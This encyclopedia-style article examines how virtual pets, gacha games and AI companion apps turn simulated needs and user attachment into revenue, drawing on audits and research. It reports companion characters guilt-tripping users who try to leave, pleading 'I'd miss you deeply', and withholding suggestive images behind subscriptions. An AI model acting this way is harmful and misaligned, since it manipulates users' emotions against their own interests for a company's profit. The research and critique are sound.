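# Commercial exploitation of simulated needs and attachment in AI companions

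## How products with simulated needs work and earn money

Virtual pets, gacha games and AI companions are products built around characters that the user can look after, collect or talk to. Virtual pets became a mass-market toy in the 1990s. Gacha games, which sell random draws for characters or items, spread with smartphones, and most AI companion apps have appeared since 2022. The character often seems to need something from the user, such as food, company or a reply, and its maker may earn money when the user responds. Many people enjoy these characters, and some take real comfort in them. The commercial problem is that a company that has built a bond between a customer and a character can also use that bond to sell things to the customer.

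### A pet, a game and a companion

The Japanese toy company Bandai released the Tamagotchi, an egg-shaped device with a small creature on its screen, in 1996. The mechanism is little more than a clock and a few counters. Manuals+'s *Tamagotchi Instructions* describe four hearts for hunger and four for happiness, which the owner fills by feeding the creature and playing with it. The device beeped at real-time intervals for food, cleaning and discipline, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Keeping Tamagotchi Alive*, and an ignored pet would die. Japanese versions then showed a tombstone, while American ones showed a gentler message about the pet returning to its home planet. Within weeks of the American release, some parents worried about how hard their children took these deaths. The toy still remained popular in the long run, and Bandai Namco's *Join Us in Celebrating Tamagotchi's 30th Anniversary*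 puts worldwide shipments at 100 million by the end of July 2025.

Gacha games rely more on scarcity than on simulated hunger. In Genshin Impact, a 2020 role-playing game from the Chinese studio miHoYo, players meet a new character through the story and then have about three weeks to spend in-app currency on draws with a small chance of producing that character. A player who has grown fond of the character can keep drawing until it appears or the money runs out. Most gacha games also guarantee the rare item after a set number of failed draws, a feature players call "pity".

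The same mechanism now appears in AI products. Talkie, a companion app from the Chinese AI company MiniMax, sells gacha draws for companion "cards", according to KrASIA's *Talkie's global traction puts MiniMax in AI's top tier, but risks loom*. One of Talkie's product managers compared its "nurturing" appeal to that of pet simulators such as Travel Frog, and a product manager at another firm called it a "companion game" rather than an AI app. A single app can therefore combine features of all three families, with a pet's neediness, a game's draws and a companion's conversation.

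An AI companion is a conversational product that people use for an ongoing personal relationship, such as friendship or romance. A language model writes the character's replies, stored notes about the user give the character something like a memory, and phone notifications let the app start a conversation. For *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an audit of five popular companion apps, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues told each character that they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app. The character in the Nomi app asked them not to go and added, "I value our friendship and would miss you deeply." Apps can also send such messages unprompted. *Counterfeit Companionship*, by the consumer group Public Citizen, describes notifications to less active users in which the companion claims to be lonely and to miss them.

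Someone at Bandai decided when the Tamagotchi would beep, but an AI companion's plea for the user to stay may come from the company's written instructions, from how it trained the model, or from the model's imitation of how people talk when someone leaves them. The user can't tell which from the plea itself.

### Attachment, dependence and related terms

A simulated need is a product's display of hunger, loneliness, distress or longing, designed or trained to prompt the user to respond. Examples include the Tamagotchi's empty hearts and Nomi's plea.

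Attachment is a bond in which a person seeks closeness to a figure, is distressed by its loss and turns to it for comfort. A child who mourns a Tamagotchi shows the distress, though the toy offers little comfort in return. An AI companion can invite all of these behaviours, because it answers at any hour and usually answers kindly. (The urge to protect something that looks vulnerable, the caregiving response, is a separate motive with its own theory.)

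A user is emotionally dependent on a companion when relying on it harms their other interests or when they cannot readily cut back. Long hours do not establish dependence. Someone who talks to a companion every evening is attached but not dependent if they sleep well, see friends and could stop next week. A user may be dependent with much less use if they have tried several times to cut down and failed.

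A parasocial relationship is a one-sided bond with a media figure or fictional character, such as a viewer's fondness for a television host who has never heard of them. The term suits gacha characters well but AI companions less so, because a companion replies and recalls what the user said last week. The relationship is still unequal because only the user pays.

Following Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer (2021), Rauh and colleagues define a dark pattern as an interface that alters the user's choices or the flow of information in a way that benefits the designer at the expense of the user's welfare, regardless of the designer's intent. Many dark patterns don't depend on affection. For example, a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X" works just as well on a user who feels nothing for the character.

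### Where the money comes from

The oldest source of income is the sale of a device. The Tamagotchi's neediness may help to sell it, but the maker earns nothing more after the sale, however much time the owner spends caring for it. Bandai's product page for the *Original Tamagotchi*, a reissue with the 1997 programming, lists a battery and seven adult forms that depend on care, with nothing further to buy.

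Subscriptions charge a fixed fee for a period. MiniMax collects a nonrefundable fee upfront in return for premium functions. A subscriber who chats for five hours a night pays the same as one who chats for five minutes, but costs more to serve. Across all MiniMax's products in the first nine months of 2025, cost of sales took about 77% of revenue, and running the models made up more than 90% of that cost. A flat fee therefore gives a company a reason to want subscribers to renew, but no direct reason to want them to chat for longer. Regular use can still help renewals, since people tend to cancel subscriptions they have stopped using. A companion's tearful goodbye could plausibly reduce churn, the share of subscribers who leave in a given period.

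In-app currency is virtual money that users buy or earn and then spend in the app on things like clothes for a character or extra generated images. All five apps in the audit by Rauh and colleagues had one. In-app currencies make real prices harder to see and tend to leave users with a small balance they can't spend, which gives them a reason to return or buy more. This income depends on purchases rather than time spent in the app, but three of the apps, Replika, Linky and Paradot, also give users currency for opening the app each day. Linky placed these daily rewards on its subscription screen, so users who came to collect them would see the subscription offer again.

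Players usually pay for random draws with that currency. Unlike with other purchases, the buyer does not know how much the wanted character will cost, since it might take one draw or a hundred. Revenue rises with the number of draws, and time matters mainly because players need some time with a character to start wanting it.

Other charges apply to the relationship itself. Some apps sell closeness through a "relationship" level that rises with certain actions and unlocks features such as greater "intimacy". Some sell memory. In Paradot, an auditor who clicked on a notice that the character was forming memories was shown a pitch to upgrade. Companies can also charge for access to the character. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025) notes that in July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released companions for paying users of its Grok chatbot and of X. None of these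 charges is hourly, but what they buy gains value as the relationship goes on, because a year of shared memories is worth more to the user than a day of them and is harder to leave behind.

Of the ways these apps earn money, advertising depends most directly on use. MiniMax books advertising revenue when a user views or clicks on an ad. HiWaifu, another of the audited apps, played an unskippable full-screen video ad every time a user opened a chat. Return visits can therefore earn a company money even from users who never pay. Advertising made up about 60% of the revenue of Talkie and its Chinese version, Xingye, in the first nine months of 2025, according to the draft prospectus that MiniMax prepared for its Hong Kong listing. KrASIA, by contrast, wrote that Talkie relied mainly on subscriptions and purchases.

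The value of data is harder to trace. People tell companions things they would not type into a search engine, and Public Citizen argues that the business rewards companies for maximising the number of users, the time they spend, and the amount of sensitive information they divulge. Linky's and Nomi's privacy policies allowed the use of data for "any purpose", and Rauh and colleagues found it unclear whether companies could train models on users' conversations. MiniMax's accounts contain no line for the sale of user data, but the company writes that its growing user base gives it feedback for improving its products. This suggests that conversations may be worth more for improving products than for sale.

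The time users spend with a product directly increases revenue from advertising and data. It increases revenue from subscriptions, currency, draws and paid features only by making people more likely to renew or buy, and it brings in no further revenue from a toy already sold. Companies treat engagement as a source of revenue. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) credits the growth of its consumer products partly to "higher user engagement", although those products include a video generator as well as Talkie.

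### How many people use AI companions

Rauh and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of active companion apps rose from 16 in 2022 to 86 in 2024 and 337 in July 2025. Public Citizen, using data from the analytics firm Appfigures, adds that more than a third of the 337 apps came out in 2025 and that the apps as a whole were on track for over $120 million in revenue that year. Such estimates usually count what users pay through app stores, so they probably miss most advertising income.

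Time spent is the better measure for 2026. Americans spent about 580 million hours on companion apps in the first quarter of 2025 and 705 million a year later, about 22% more, according to data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower reported by DatingNews. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) also shows time on all generative AI apps more than doubling in the first half of 2026, from 17.2 billion hours to a projected 36 billion. DatingNews reported that doubling as global time on companion apps, which looks like a misreading. In the same release, Sensor Tower expected in-app revenue from AI apps to pass $4 billion in those six months, and companion apps are a small business by comparison.

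Few US adults say they use chatbots for companionship. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 4% said they ever used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Among adults under 30, the shares were 7% and 20%, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). A Sensor Tower survey found that 12% of people aged 18 to 24 had used a companion app in the previous three months, and only a third of those users were looking for authentic companionship.

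Surveys of teenagers give much higher numbers. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children and media, found in 2025 that 72% of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion at least once and that 52% were regular users. Most of the gap probably comes from the difference between asking whether people have ever tried a companion and asking whether they use a chatbot for company. Only 33% of the teenagers used companions for social interaction and relationships, a category that included practising conversation. The lower figure for American adults, 4%, still represents around ten million people.

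The largest apps have millions of monthly users. Character.AI has claimed 20 million, and Talkie and Xingye together averaged 20.1 million in the first nine months of 2025. About 1.39 million people paid for Talkie or Xingye at least once during that period. Dividing payers by users does not give a conversion rate, because the number of payers is a nine-month total and the number of users is a monthly average. Still, most users of these two apps seem to pay nothing, which helps explain why the apps show advertisements.

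### When a practice exploits attachment

Neither a strong bond nor a large bill shows that anyone has been wronged. People spend freely on dogs, football clubs and novels, and would defend the spending if asked. A workable test has to pick out the cases they would not defend: *a practice exploits attachment when it uses the bond to obtain money, time or data that the user would not give on reflection.*

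"On reflection" here means considering the price, clearly understanding that software produced the display of need, and having no character pleading on the screen. The company's intent doesn't matter, so a habit that a model picked up in training can fail the test. The user doesn't have to be dependent either. A user who pays for one more month out of guilt and then leaves has lost only a little money, but the company used the bond to get it. A person can also become dependent on a free companion that carries no advertising and never asks them to stay. That is a real harm, but it isn't exploitation in this sense.

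The test is hard to apply because nobody can observe what a user would have done on reflection. Researchers have to infer it from regret, refund requests, attempts to cut down, or experiments that remove the emotional appeal and see whether people still pay. Each is an imperfect substitute. Some people regret purchases for reasons unrelated to the character, and a contented user may never have reflected on the purchase.

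Some cases are still easy to judge. Suppose a subscriber decides after reflection to cancel, tells the companion, reads that it will miss them deeply, and keeps paying because leaving now feels cruel. The message displays distress but gives them no new information about the service, and the company collects another month's fee. A message like Nomi's reply to the auditors could have this effect, though a single reply to a researcher does not show how often such messages work on customers.

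By contrast, a player who buys a game once may grow very fond of a pet in it that gets hungry and needs feeding. The company can't exploit that attachment if the pet's needs pause while the game is off, and the game sells nothing further and collects no data. The original Tamagotchi was slightly less benign because its clock kept running during school lessons, so caring for it could take up time that a child, or at least a parent, would rather have spent on something else. But Bandai earned nothing from those interruptions, so it had little commercial reason to make them more frequent.

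Some characters thank the user for a gift. The auditors working with Rauh disagreed about whether such a message, sent after a purchase, counted as a dark pattern. In its defence, the thanks come after the user has paid, and the reaction may be what the user was paying for. A gift that got no response would be a worse product. But the gratitude implies that the character has benefited, which it has not, and a warm response to one purchase may encourage the next. The answer probably depends on details that a screenshot cannot show: whether the warmth increases with the price, whether the character becomes cold or sulks when the gifts stop, and whether people who are thanked go on to buy things they later regret.

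## Why a simulated need could lead people to pay: theory and predictions

A display of need earns money only if people respond to it and some of them then pay for something they would not otherwise have bought. Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, began studying how people respond in 1997, when the Tamagotchi was new. Legal scholars connected this response to commerce a few years later. A detailed psychological account of why a product's apparent distress might keep customers is much more recent, and researchers have not yet tested its main predictions.

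### From the Tamagotchi to a pleading vacuum cleaner

Turkle (2007), in *Authenticity in the age of digital companions*, called nurturance the "killer app" for bonding with computers. She argued that behaviours such as eye contact press "Darwinian buttons". Humans evolved among creatures whose attention was real and never had to tell it from an imitation. People want to look after the machine, and then they want it to care about them. In this account, attachment grows out of looking after something.

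Turkle gave Furbies, furry toy robots that seemed to learn English, to 30 primary-school-age children. When the toys began to break, most of the children refused a replacement and wanted their own Furby "cured". She worried mainly about how such bonds would affect people's idea of a real relationship, and wrote little about prices. But she expected that designers might build later robots specifically to engage people by asking for their care.

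The worry about commercial exploitation came from people who studied online shopping. Heckman and Wobbrock (2000), in *Put Your Best Face Forward*, warned that shoppers might treat a lifelike software agent as if it were alive, competent and trustworthy. Legal scholar Ian Kerr developed the idea in *Bots, Babes and the Californication of Commerce* (2004). In *Ian Kerr 1965-2019*, a Jotwell memorial collection, MIT robot ethicist Kate Darling summarises his argument that companies could use people's friendship-like trust in a bot to persuade them to reveal personal data and more, with their apparent consent.

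Bots of this kind were already chatting to teenagers in the early 2000s. One, ElleGirl, had the persona of a 16-year-old redhead who liked kickboxing. When lonely teenagers told it they loved it, it said it loved them too. Most such marketing bots ran on software from ActiveBuddy. In WNYC Studios' *Online Buddies Hawking Products*, a vice president of the company defended the practice as "a game" and saw no harm in being friendly.

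*Unfair and Deceptive Robots* (Hartzog, 2015) describes a customer who, unlike Kerr's, knows whose side the bot is on. Hartzog's family owned a robot vacuum cleaner called Rocco, and he imagined a future version with a cute face and a voice, sold by a less scrupulous company. After years of service and bad jokes, this Rocco starts to sputter, calls him "Daddy" and tells him that it will die without a new software upgrade. Hartzog knows what Rocco is and who would get the money, so if he pays, it is because he can't bear to refuse.

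Darling based a similar hypothetical case on *Her*, the 2013 film about a man in love with an AI voice assistant. In Literary Hub's *On What Emotional Attachment to Robots Might Mean for the Future*, an excerpt from her 2021 book *The New Breed*, she imagines the company telling users to buy a $20,000 upgrade or lose the assistant. The assistant wouldn't need to plead, because the man would empty his savings to get it back. Unlike Hartzog's owner, who pays out of pity, he would be paying to avoid a loss of his own.

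### Seeking comfort and giving it

Psychologists distinguish between the motives for attachment and caregiving. Attachment theory began as an account of infants and their caregivers, in which stress triggers an innate system that prompts the child to seek someone who offers protection. The caregiving system moves people to protect or comfort someone who seems distressed. De Freitas (2026) argues in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that AI companions engage both systems.

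His case for attachment rests on four markers:

- **Proximity maintenance** is the wish to keep the figure close. Fourteen users of the companion app Replika told interviewers that they talked to it daily, and some left it open while they worked. Replika users in another study rated the companion as closer than anyone in their lives except a family member. ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship.
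- **Separation distress** is the grief and longing that follow a loss, which some users have expressed after app updates.
- **A safe haven** is a figure to turn to when upset. In experiments, talking to a companion brought temporary relief from loneliness.
- **A secure base** gives someone the confidence to go off and do other things. In a six-week study, students who used a wellness companion felt more connected to their university than students without one.

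De Freitas concedes that the evidence for a secure base is the most tentative. That evidence is important for distinguishing attachment from dependence, because a secure base helps people with the rest of their lives, while dependence interferes. Daily use and a feeling of closeness could also reflect a strong habit, and people who still use an app probably think better of it than those who quit.

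De Freitas then compares companions with other things people get attached to, using seven features that he expects to intensify the bond. Objects are always available and celebrities seem to have minds, but in his table neither has any other feature. Pets respond to their owners, are available, seem sentient, don't judge and need care. Other people can also empathise and validate feelings, but they are sometimes busy or critical. Companions appear to have all seven features, so De Freitas calls them "hyper attachment objects". The comparison is a hypothesis, since nobody has shown that each added feature strengthens the bond or that the seven count equally.

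He also describes the recruitment of caregiving as something that sets companions apart, but his own table lists it for pets and people too, and the children Turkle studied were caring for Furbies in the 1990s. The combination of simulated need and consolation is newer. A Tamagotchi could seem to need its owner but could not console them after a bad day, whereas a companion can do both in the same conversation.

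When an AI companion appears hurt by a goodbye, a user who leaves gives up a source of comfort and also abandons a companion that seems to need them. De Freitas calls this a "double whammy" and draws two predictions from it.

The first prediction is that stronger attachment should make simulated distress more effective. An experimenter could build up attachment in half the participants, through personalisation or repeated conversations, and then show some people in each half a plea to stay and others a neutral goodbye. The prediction would hold if the plea kept the attached participants chatting for five extra minutes and the others for only one. If it added one minute for both groups, the plea would work but attachment would not amplify its effect. De Freitas cites evidence that manipulative farewells increase engagement in a general-population sample, but most people in such a sample have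 no bond with the character, so the result cannot settle whether attachment amplifies the effect.

The prediction could also fail because users who trust that a companion will be there tomorrow may find it easy to log off, even if they are strongly attached. Researchers associate unreliable attachment figures with anxiety and a stronger search for reassurance, so a plea might work best on users whose attachment is insecure, regardless of its strength.

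The second prediction is that guilt and felt responsibility help to explain the link between heavy use and reduced human contact, even after researchers account for comfort-seeking. This is based on De Freitas's suggestion that some users feel responsible for the companion and give it the care they would have given to friends or family. Common explanations for the link are that the companion satisfies users' need for company or that they prefer it to unpredictable humans. A survey could find the predicted pattern without establishing the cause, because people who feel guilty easily may withdraw from friends for other reasons.

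Neither prediction is about payment. Someone who keeps talking to a companion for ten more minutes out of pity can still cancel their subscription, so explaining why a simulated need could lead people to pay requires a further step.

### What a lower cancellation rate is worth

Suppose that a companion costs $20 a month and that 10% of subscribers cancel each month. (These are illustrative figures, not any company's accounts.) Everyone pays for the first month, 90% pay for the second, 81% for the third, and so on. The expected total from one subscriber is 20 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), which comes to $200. In general:

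*expected lifetime revenue = monthly price ÷ monthly churn*

If pleas from the character cut churn to 8%, the figure rises to $250. To earn as much by raising its price instead, the company would have to charge $25 and lose no customers over the increase. If the pleas annoy people and churn rises to 12%, the figure falls to about $167.

Because the possible gain of $50 is larger than the possible loss of $33, the plea could raise revenue even if most subscribers disliked it. Suppose it works on 40% of subscribers, whose churn falls to 8%, and repels the other 60%, whose churn rises to 12%. Average lifetime revenue is still $200. If the plea worked on 45%, the company would earn more than it would without the plea. A short trial might not show this, because cancellations would rise in the first month and the extra revenue from those who stayed would arrive much later.

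The sum leaves out the cost of running the model, which matters under a flat fee. Suppose each subscriber costs $12 a month to serve, leaving a margin of $8 and a lifetime profit of $80 at 10% churn. If pleas cut churn to 8% but lengthen conversations and raise the cost to $14, profit falls to $75. A company that relies on subscriptions therefore has more reason to make the character plead when someone cancels than when someone says goodnight. An app funded by advertising could gain from both kinds of plea.

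The formula also assumes that the same share of subscribers leaves every month and that annoyed users harm the company only by leaving. Bad publicity could also deter new customers, a loss that churn among existing subscribers doesn't measure. So the calculation shows only that a company has a motive to use the pleas if it finds they work well enough.

### Why leaving becomes more expensive

Attachment can also raise the price a user will accept. The user may be able to copy a year of chat logs, but a rival cannot easily reproduce the character's way of talking, which depends on the provider's model and stored notes. So an equally capable companion from another provider is a poor substitute, much as a new Furby was for the children Turkle studied.

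If a rival offers an equally good companion for $20 a month, a user who would pay $120 to keep the shared history and expects to stay another year should accept a price of up to $30 a month from the current provider. In general, the most the provider can charge above the rival's monthly price is the value of what the user would lose by switching, divided by the number of months they expect to stay. A new user has no shared history to lose and will pay only $20. The company therefore has a reason to charge little at first and more once the bond has formed.

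Sony's pricing plan for its robot dog AIBO could have worked this way. Darling reports that the dog cost $2,899.99, including three years of the required cloud service, and Sony had not announced what it would charge afterwards. She points out that a subscription is a sensible way to cover server costs, since only people who keep the dog go on paying. But owners had grieved over the "deaths" of earlier AIBOs. Darling asks whether Sony would base the fee on its costs or on what a household would pay to keep the dog alive, which owners could not tell from the pricing plan alone.

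As Hartzog recounts in the Jotwell collection, Kerr argued in a 2002 article on internet service providers that users depend on a provider while the provider can do without any one of them. Kerr said this imbalance encourages the provider to put its own interests first. Users of an AI companion depend on the provider for the relationship itself.

### The argument that this is exploitation

The case that a commercial plea exploits attachment, by obtaining what the user would not give on reflection, rests on four premises.

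*People respond to a simulated need even when they know it is simulated.* Knowing how a machine works does not reliably stop the response. Turkle and her colleagues showed 30 children the inner workings of Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT, including the instructions scrolling on a screen. Within minutes the children were competing for its attention again. Cynthia Breazeal knew how Kismet, another MIT robot, worked because she was its chief programmer, yet she felt a sharp sense of loss when she had to leave it behind. These cases weaken the usual objection that adults know a companion is fiction. ActiveBuddy's vice president raised that objection about ElleGirl, telling WNYC Studios that the software explained what it was at the first hello.

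These cases don't show that anyone would pay, and people also cry at films without being wronged. This objection rebuts a charge of deception, at least where the product is clearly labelled. It doesn't rebut a charge of exploitation, because someone who knows the need is simulated can still feel emotionally drawn to respond, as the owner does in Hartzog's Rocco example.

*The displayed need gives the user no good reason to pay.* A dog's hunger is a reason to buy dog food because the food ends the hunger, but a subscription fee has no such connection to an AI companion's longing. Even someone who thinks software might one day have feelings would need a reason to believe that paying relieves those feelings. Sometimes the plea contains a fact, such as that the character will stop working if the account lapses, but the company can state that in a plain notice without showing a coughing character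 with big round eyes.

*The company benefits from placing the display of need where the user decides whether to pay or leave.* All entertainment sells emotion, and other businesses also profit from love, including wedding photographers and pet-food makers, as Darling notes. But a companion can beg a user to stay when they try to leave, whereas a filmgoer pays before the film begins and its characters can't respond to them. Figueroa (2026) argues in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* that people talk to a companion expecting care and understanding, so they don't listen to it as they would to a salesman.

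Figueroa's example comes from the researcher Claire Boine, who had set Replika to friendship mode. Within three minutes of downloading the app, and after sixteen messages, it told her "I miss you" and offered to send a selfie. The picture was suggestive but blurred, and she had to subscribe to see it clearly. She had not had time to form a real bond, so the episode is better evidence of a sales pitch worded like a message from a friend than of the effects of attachment.

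Consumer law distinguishes emotional selling from obstruction. Hartzog cites the US Federal Trade Commission's position that a sales technique is unfair when it unreasonably creates or exploits an obstacle to a customer's free decision. In one of his examples, a dance studio's salesmen would not let a customer leave the room until the customer signed a contract. By contrast, the user of an AI companion can always close the app. Whether guilt is enough of an obstacle is a matter of degree, and Hartzog expected regulators to find emotional exploitation harder to define than deception.

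*Some users then give what they would not have given on reflection.* The objection to this premise is that users are paying for real comfort, and many of them are. De Freitas cites an experiment in which an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger did. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, argue more broadly that AI companions exploit loneliness and commodify intimacy, but the narrower argument here is compatible with comfort being worth buying. A physiotherapist who relieves a patient's pain would still behave badly by weeping when the patient tried to stop the sessions. De Freitas similarly proposes that companions stay available and empathetic but stop showing distress when users leave.

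A companion's apparent need is sometimes part of its benefit. Turkle describes Ruth, a 72-year-old nursing-home resident whose son had broken off contact. She stroked Paro, a robot seal, told it that she knew it was sad, and comforted herself by comforting it. A companion that never seemed to need anything might help someone like Ruth less. This is a reason to let characters sometimes seem sad, but it does not justify making them seem sad because a payment is due.

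Adults may also consent to being influenced. Darling gives the example of an early Fitbit, an activity tracker that displayed a flower which grew as its owner walked. The design used the owner's urge to nurture to encourage something the owner already wanted. General consent to a persuasive product is weaker evidence of consent to a particular plea, partly because people's defences vary. *Socio Digital Vulnerability* (2023) reports some legal scholars' view that vulnerability depends on context and comes in degrees, so everyone is sometimes vulnerable. For example, someone who once dismissed a character's plea may pay months later, in the week after a funeral.

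Darling's hardest case is the person who understands everything and would still go bankrupt over a social robot. If they endorse the spending after calm reflection, the definition seems not to cover the company's conduct. But then it would not cover the Victorian dog thieves she mentions either, because an owner might reflect calmly and still pay the ransom. The user has to be able to reflect on the terms as well as the payment, and the best time to ask them is before the attachment forms. Someone who would have signed up knowing that the price might double once they loved the character has made an expensive choice, but if they would have declined, the company is charging them for a bond that it encouraged them to form.

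## Product audits: what the apps are built to do

A company with a motive to make its characters plead may still choose not to, so researchers audit products to find out which ones do it. They use a product as a customer would, record what appears on the screen and sort it into categories. Early audits looked at children's games, where people wrote the characters' lines. More recent ones cover companions and toys whose replies come from a language model, which makes it harder to tell why a character begs someone to stay.

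### Children's apps

Meyer, Adkins and colleagues (2019), in *Advertising in Young Children's Apps*, examined 135 apps that children aged five and under used or that the Google Play store offered for that age group. Of these, 129 contained advertising and 40 sold items during play. To build their categories, two researchers played 30 of the apps and took notes on anything commercial. Two team members then applied the categories to 45 apps and agreed almost perfectly (kappa = 0.96).

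Familiar characters often promoted purchases. In *Strawberry Shortcake Bake Shop*, the child could cut a cake with a free wooden knife or a paid metal one, and Strawberry Shortcake always praised the paid tool. A researcher who bought it found that it cut the cake in one swipe, while the wooden knife was slow and made the job hard to finish. Characters in some apps looked disappointed when the child did not choose a locked item. A news story quoted by BioSocial Methods (2018) described a character that would cry if the child did not buy something, but the published article mentions disappointment and disapproval, not crying. Meyer and colleagues called such selling a misuse of parasocial relationships, because young children trust characters they know. Their examples show that the practice existed, but they did not count how many characters behaved this way.

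*Prevalence and Characteristics of Manipulative Design in Mobile Applications Used by Children* (Radesky, Hiniker and colleagues, 2022) examined 133 apps used by 160 children aged three to five who had their own tablet or phone. The sample included up to three of each child's most-used apps. Two coders played each app for 10 to 15 minutes and recorded whether it had each of 11 features. Characters pressed the child to keep playing in 25% of the apps and to buy something in 19%. On the store page of *Kick the Buddy*, the character told players, "Don't just stand there, buy something!" In *Todo Math*, a character appeared with a large tear in its eye when the child reached a prompt to sign up for a free trial.

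Two-thirds of the children used at least one app in which a character promoted purchases. If each child had picked three of the 133 apps at random, fewer than half would have encountered such a character, so the practice was more common in the apps that many children used. Free apps had a median of three manipulative features, compared with one in paid apps. Children whose parents had not finished a four-year degree faced more pressure to buy.

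These rates may be too high for children's apps in general, since the researchers looked only at the apps that held each child's attention longest. Their category is also broader than simulated need, because it includes taunts and invitations to come back for a prize. Autoplay was the only one of the 11 features found in apps from the nonprofit PBS KIDS, so developers can evidently keep small children interested without the others.

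In a later audit, *Playful but Persuasive*, Krahl, Hartwig and colleagues (2025) examined 20 free apps popular in German-speaking countries. Every app had at least 50 million downloads and Google's "Teacher Approved" badge. Two researchers each spent an hour in each app acting like a four-year-old. They tapped the most eye-catching thing first, accepted every offer and treated advertisements as part of the game. They found "emotional or sensory manipulation" in 13 of the 20 apps. The category also covers cuteness, such as a pet-shop icon that blew kisses, so this result doesn't mean that sad characters have become more common since 2022.

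Some of the examples tie a simulated need directly to revenue. *Bubbu's Pet Cat* showed a sad pet and sent emotional notifications urging the child to return. It also displayed 108 advertisements in two hours of play, more than any other app. In one screenshot, a pet demands food that the child can unlock only by watching an advertisement, which earns the developer a fee.

Krahl and colleagues also noticed that the apps added advertisements and purchase prompts as play went on. A company might do this so that children grow fond of the characters before the app shows them any, or it might just want new players to get past the first screen. Only adults played the apps in these three audits, so nobody observed whether a child felt sorry for the pet or watched the advertisement because of it.

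### Five companion apps, from sign-up to cancellation

Rauh and colleagues applied similar methods to AI companions in November 2025. From a list of more than 130 apps, they chose the five with the most users among those that simulate a relationship and let users customise the character. A researcher followed a script through each app in three stages. The researcher first signed up and created a character, then explored everything available without payment, and finally bought in-app currency and a subscription, tried the paid features and went through the steps to cancel. The researcher also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications arrived. The whole team annotated recordings of the sign-up stage, and two people independently annotated each app's later stages.

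| App | Information flow | Choice architecture | Other dark patterns | Anthropomorphism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 18 | 19 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 25 | 18 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 13 | 25 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 20 | 58 |
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 13 | 51 |
| **Total** | **87** | **100** | **89** | **171** |

Information-flow patterns withhold or distort what the user needs to know. HiWaifu, for example, listed features as free and mentioned their limits in the fine print. Choice-architecture patterns steer the user toward certain options, and just over half of these presented options unequally, mostly through buttons. Anthropomorphism means presenting the character as human-like. In 61 of the 171 instances, the app implied that the character had emotions, desires or other inner states, and in 46 it implied that the character could act in the physical world, such as by going out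 for coffee with the user.

The numbers are counts of what annotators noticed, so an app with more screens gives them more to find. Many of the dark patterns don't depend on affection, so the first two columns are better evidence of aggressive selling than of exploited attachment. Human-like design isn't necessarily unwelcome, since 22 of the app-store reviews that the team matched to it were positive and 16 were negative.

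A smaller group of features uses the relationship itself. Linky, Paradot and Replika each track the level of a user's relationship with a character. In Paradot, users earn "relationship points" towards the next level. The Tamagotchi's hearts emptied over time and made neglect visible, whereas relationship levels reward use. The levels also give users something to lose if they move to another app.

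All five apps encouraged people to return regularly, a pattern that game researchers call "playing by appointment". Three gave users currency each day, and Linky and Paradot gave users currency for turning on notifications. Even without a daily reward, an app could have the character express worry after the user had been away. Replika kept a "diary" of what the character supposedly did and thought while the user was away, and some entries seemed to invite the user to disclose more.

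Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, and the settings for turning them off were spread over two screens. It also lets users message one another, and the auditors could not always tell whether a message came from a person or a character. This matters for exploitation because users can't properly reflect on a display of longing if they don't know software produced it.

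Linky has slot-machine mini-games and gacha games, in which users spend in-app currency on random draws for cards of varying rarity. The annotators disagreed about whether offering such draws without a warning was a dark pattern. Random draws can appeal to people who don't care about the characters, so whether Linky's draws exploit attachment depends on what is on the cards and how the user came to want them.

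Replika shows the user's own character behind its subscription offers, so the user sees the character while deciding whether to pay. The character also expresses pleasure when the user buys things for it. The placement may be innocent, since Replika normally shows the character standing in its room and a designer could simply have laid the offer over that view. Rauh and colleagues did not test whether the character's presence increased subscriptions. Still, someone at the company had to decide what the screen would contain, whereas no one can say with confidence that a line of generated chat was chosen deliberately.

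The apps' replies to the message announcing cancellation varied widely. Nomi's character begged the auditors not to go. Replika's asked what was making them want to cancel "our chats", and Linky's asked, "Why would you do that?" HiWaifu's reply was slightly guilt-inducing but ended with the character walking away. Paradot sent only a picture of the character with a blank expression. Each was a single reply, and a second attempt might have gone differently.

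The auditors were also new users. Across the apps, characters expressed vulnerability and pining from the start of the conversation, before any bond could have formed. The auditors' short walk-throughs couldn't show how characters behave after months of use, when memory and relationship levels should have more influence. A character with a year of stored conversations might plead more persuasively for the user to stay, or it might routinely accept a goodnight without protest.

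### What companions reply to a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) measured how often characters resist a goodbye, using 200 replies from each of six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. Flourish is a wellness companion from a public benefit corporation, and the researchers expected it to behave better than the others.

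The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to simulate the user. After four exchanges of small talk, they sent a goodbye chosen at random from a fixed list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the app's reply. They used a new account or a fresh conversation each time so that the app could not draw on earlier conversations. Two coders labelled the replies separately and agreed on nearly all of them. The abstract describes the 1,200 messages as "real farewells", although the users were simulated.

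The coders sorted manipulative farewells, meaning replies that use guilt, curiosity, pressure or simulated restraint to delay leaving, into six tactics:

| Tactic | What the reply does | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts the character | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
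| Emotional pressure to respond | Presses the user with questions | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at a benefit for staying | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | Implies that the user can't leave without permission | "No, you're not going" | 13% |
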